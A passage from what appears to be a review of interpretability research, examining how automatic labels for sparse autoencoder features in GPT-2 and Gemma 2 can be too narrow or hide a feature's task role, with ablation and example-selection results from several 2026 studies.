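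None of the 300 prompts was about cryptography, but in 45 of them the object that changed hands was "the keys". The feature barely activated on the other 255. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 "keys" prompts (93.3%), compared with 19 of the others (7.5%). Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially proposed that the word "keys" activated the model's concept of a cryptographic key, which then interfered with choosing the name.

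The label is too narrow, since the feature also fires on physical keys. It also promotes the words "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but they look more like continuations of "key", as in "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding". "The word *key* or *keys*" would be a better label, and it would have made the interference explanation much less tempting.

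Three checks counted against that story:

- Removing the feature from the 45 prompts did not restore the right answers. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change from three correct answers to two.
- A classifier that read the model's activations directly predicted failure as well as one that used the 100 features most strongly linked to failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.929 and 0.927.
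- In five runs with different random prompts, the model always failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but feature 17,491 had the largest difference in only one run.

The ablation is the most informative check, but it covers only one feature in one layer. Several features might share the effect, or it might arise in an earlier layer. The last check is weaker than it seems, because the features that ranked first in the other runs were also among the top five in the original run, with differences nearly as large as feature 17,491's. Small changes in the prompts were therefore enough to reorder them.

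The model may have failed without confusing any meanings. "The keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car", so the model may have predicted "the" instead of a person's name. Checking what it wrote in the 42 failures would test this.

### Task roles that a label can hide

The same audit found a feature that may have the opposite problem. Feature 10,036 had an average activation of 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. Its label, which refers to providing opportunities or offering something to others, sounds like a topic. But the feature fires most strongly on words such as "to", "unto" and "onto", and in this task "to" comes just before the name. It might therefore signal that a recipient comes next, as an execution feature would. Someone who relied on the label would probably not have considered this role. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat the finding as only weak evidence,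 because the difference in activation is moderate and they did not trace the feature's connection to the known circuit for the task.

Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, searched for features by their relation to performance instead of by label. They wanted to know which features distinguish useful sets of prompt examples from less useful ones. For each of 64 queries, they sampled 32 sets of examples and measured how much each set helped the model compared with having no examples. They then compared pairs of sets for the same query and scored each feature j by

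score(j) = average of (difference in usefulness × difference in activation of j) / (standard deviation of the activation difference)

A feature has a high positive score if it tends to be more active when the examples are more useful. Hao and colleagues kept the 512 most positive and 512 most negative features for Gemma 2 2B. They then used these scores to choose among ready-made sets of four examples on four classification tasks. Average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 73.0% when they chose examples whose SAE features resembled the query's and 69.9% when they chose at random.

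A label based only on the passages where a feature fires can miss how the feature relates to the task. One of these features fires on restaurant reviews such as "desserts; got favorable reviews", so a labelling model might reasonably call it "praise for food and service". Hao and colleagues think it links an opinion to the thing being judged, which the task requires. Another feature fires on praise for laptops, but it is more active on less useful examples. They suggest that it responds to generic praise that isn't about the aspect in question, a detail that a label like "positive comments about laptops" would leave out.

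Hao and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes the improvement, and their control results are another reason for caution. When a version of their method used only the selected features to find similar examples, average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 72.1% for randomly chosen features. So the selected features carry some extra information, but most of the performance doesn't depend on which features the method uses.

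In their transfer tests, using features found on one dataset to pick examples for another reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that the features have a role in many tasks, because random features would probably transfer well too. The overlap between datasets is better evidence. Each dataset has 1,024 selected features out of 16,384, so two datasets would share about 64 by chance. They share between 87 and 207, with the most overlap between restaurant and laptop reviews. A modest number of features therefore seem to be related to usefulness in more than one task, and the rest are mostly specific to a dataset.

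### Narrow features with wide effects

Some features do track a single word, and they show how much a correct narrow label can predict. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features in six models. A feature qualified if its strongest activation was well above the next strongest and at least 60% of its 20 top tokens were forms of the same complete word. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of qualifying features was only 0.47% of the number of features in one layer. A label that names a single word should therefore rarely be correct, at least by this strict definition.

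Automatic labels can also be too vague for these features. In GPT-2 small, only 64% of the labels for single-word features contained the word. The others may have described the word's meaning or a wider group it belongs to.

Cho and colleagues identified features to ablate by comparing the features' directions with the model's word vectors. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing such a feature lowered the model's score for the feature's word significantly more than removing a comparable feature did. The narrow label correctly predicts this effect.

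But the effect isn't always confined to the word. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Early removals disrupted the following layers more, partly because more layers follow them, but this still means a feature for one word can affect much of the later computation. An early Paris feature could help the model recognise a capital, a French city or a completed example, so the label "Paris" would correctly describe what the feature detects but not its full role in a circuit.

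The choice of SAE matters here too. Cho and colleagues removed each feature and checked whether a word's rank among the model's predictions, read at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection on Gemma 2, the figure was 62 to 71%. The main tests used the two collections on different models, so the models may account for some of the gap. Even so, a feature could appear essential in a circuit diagram made with one SAE while the corresponding feature appears redundant in a diagram made with another.

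Suppose a circuit for naming capitals contains a detector labelled "Paris". A reader would conclude that the circuit includes a special route for France, and might leave the feature out when explaining how the model gets from Kenya to Nairobi. If the feature actually fires on every capital, that explanation omits the part of the circuit that identifies the task. This is easy to check by removing the feature on prompts that never mention France or Paris. If the model then gets worse at naming other capitals, the label is too narrow. If nothing changes, the test is worth repeating with related features also removed and with a different SAE.
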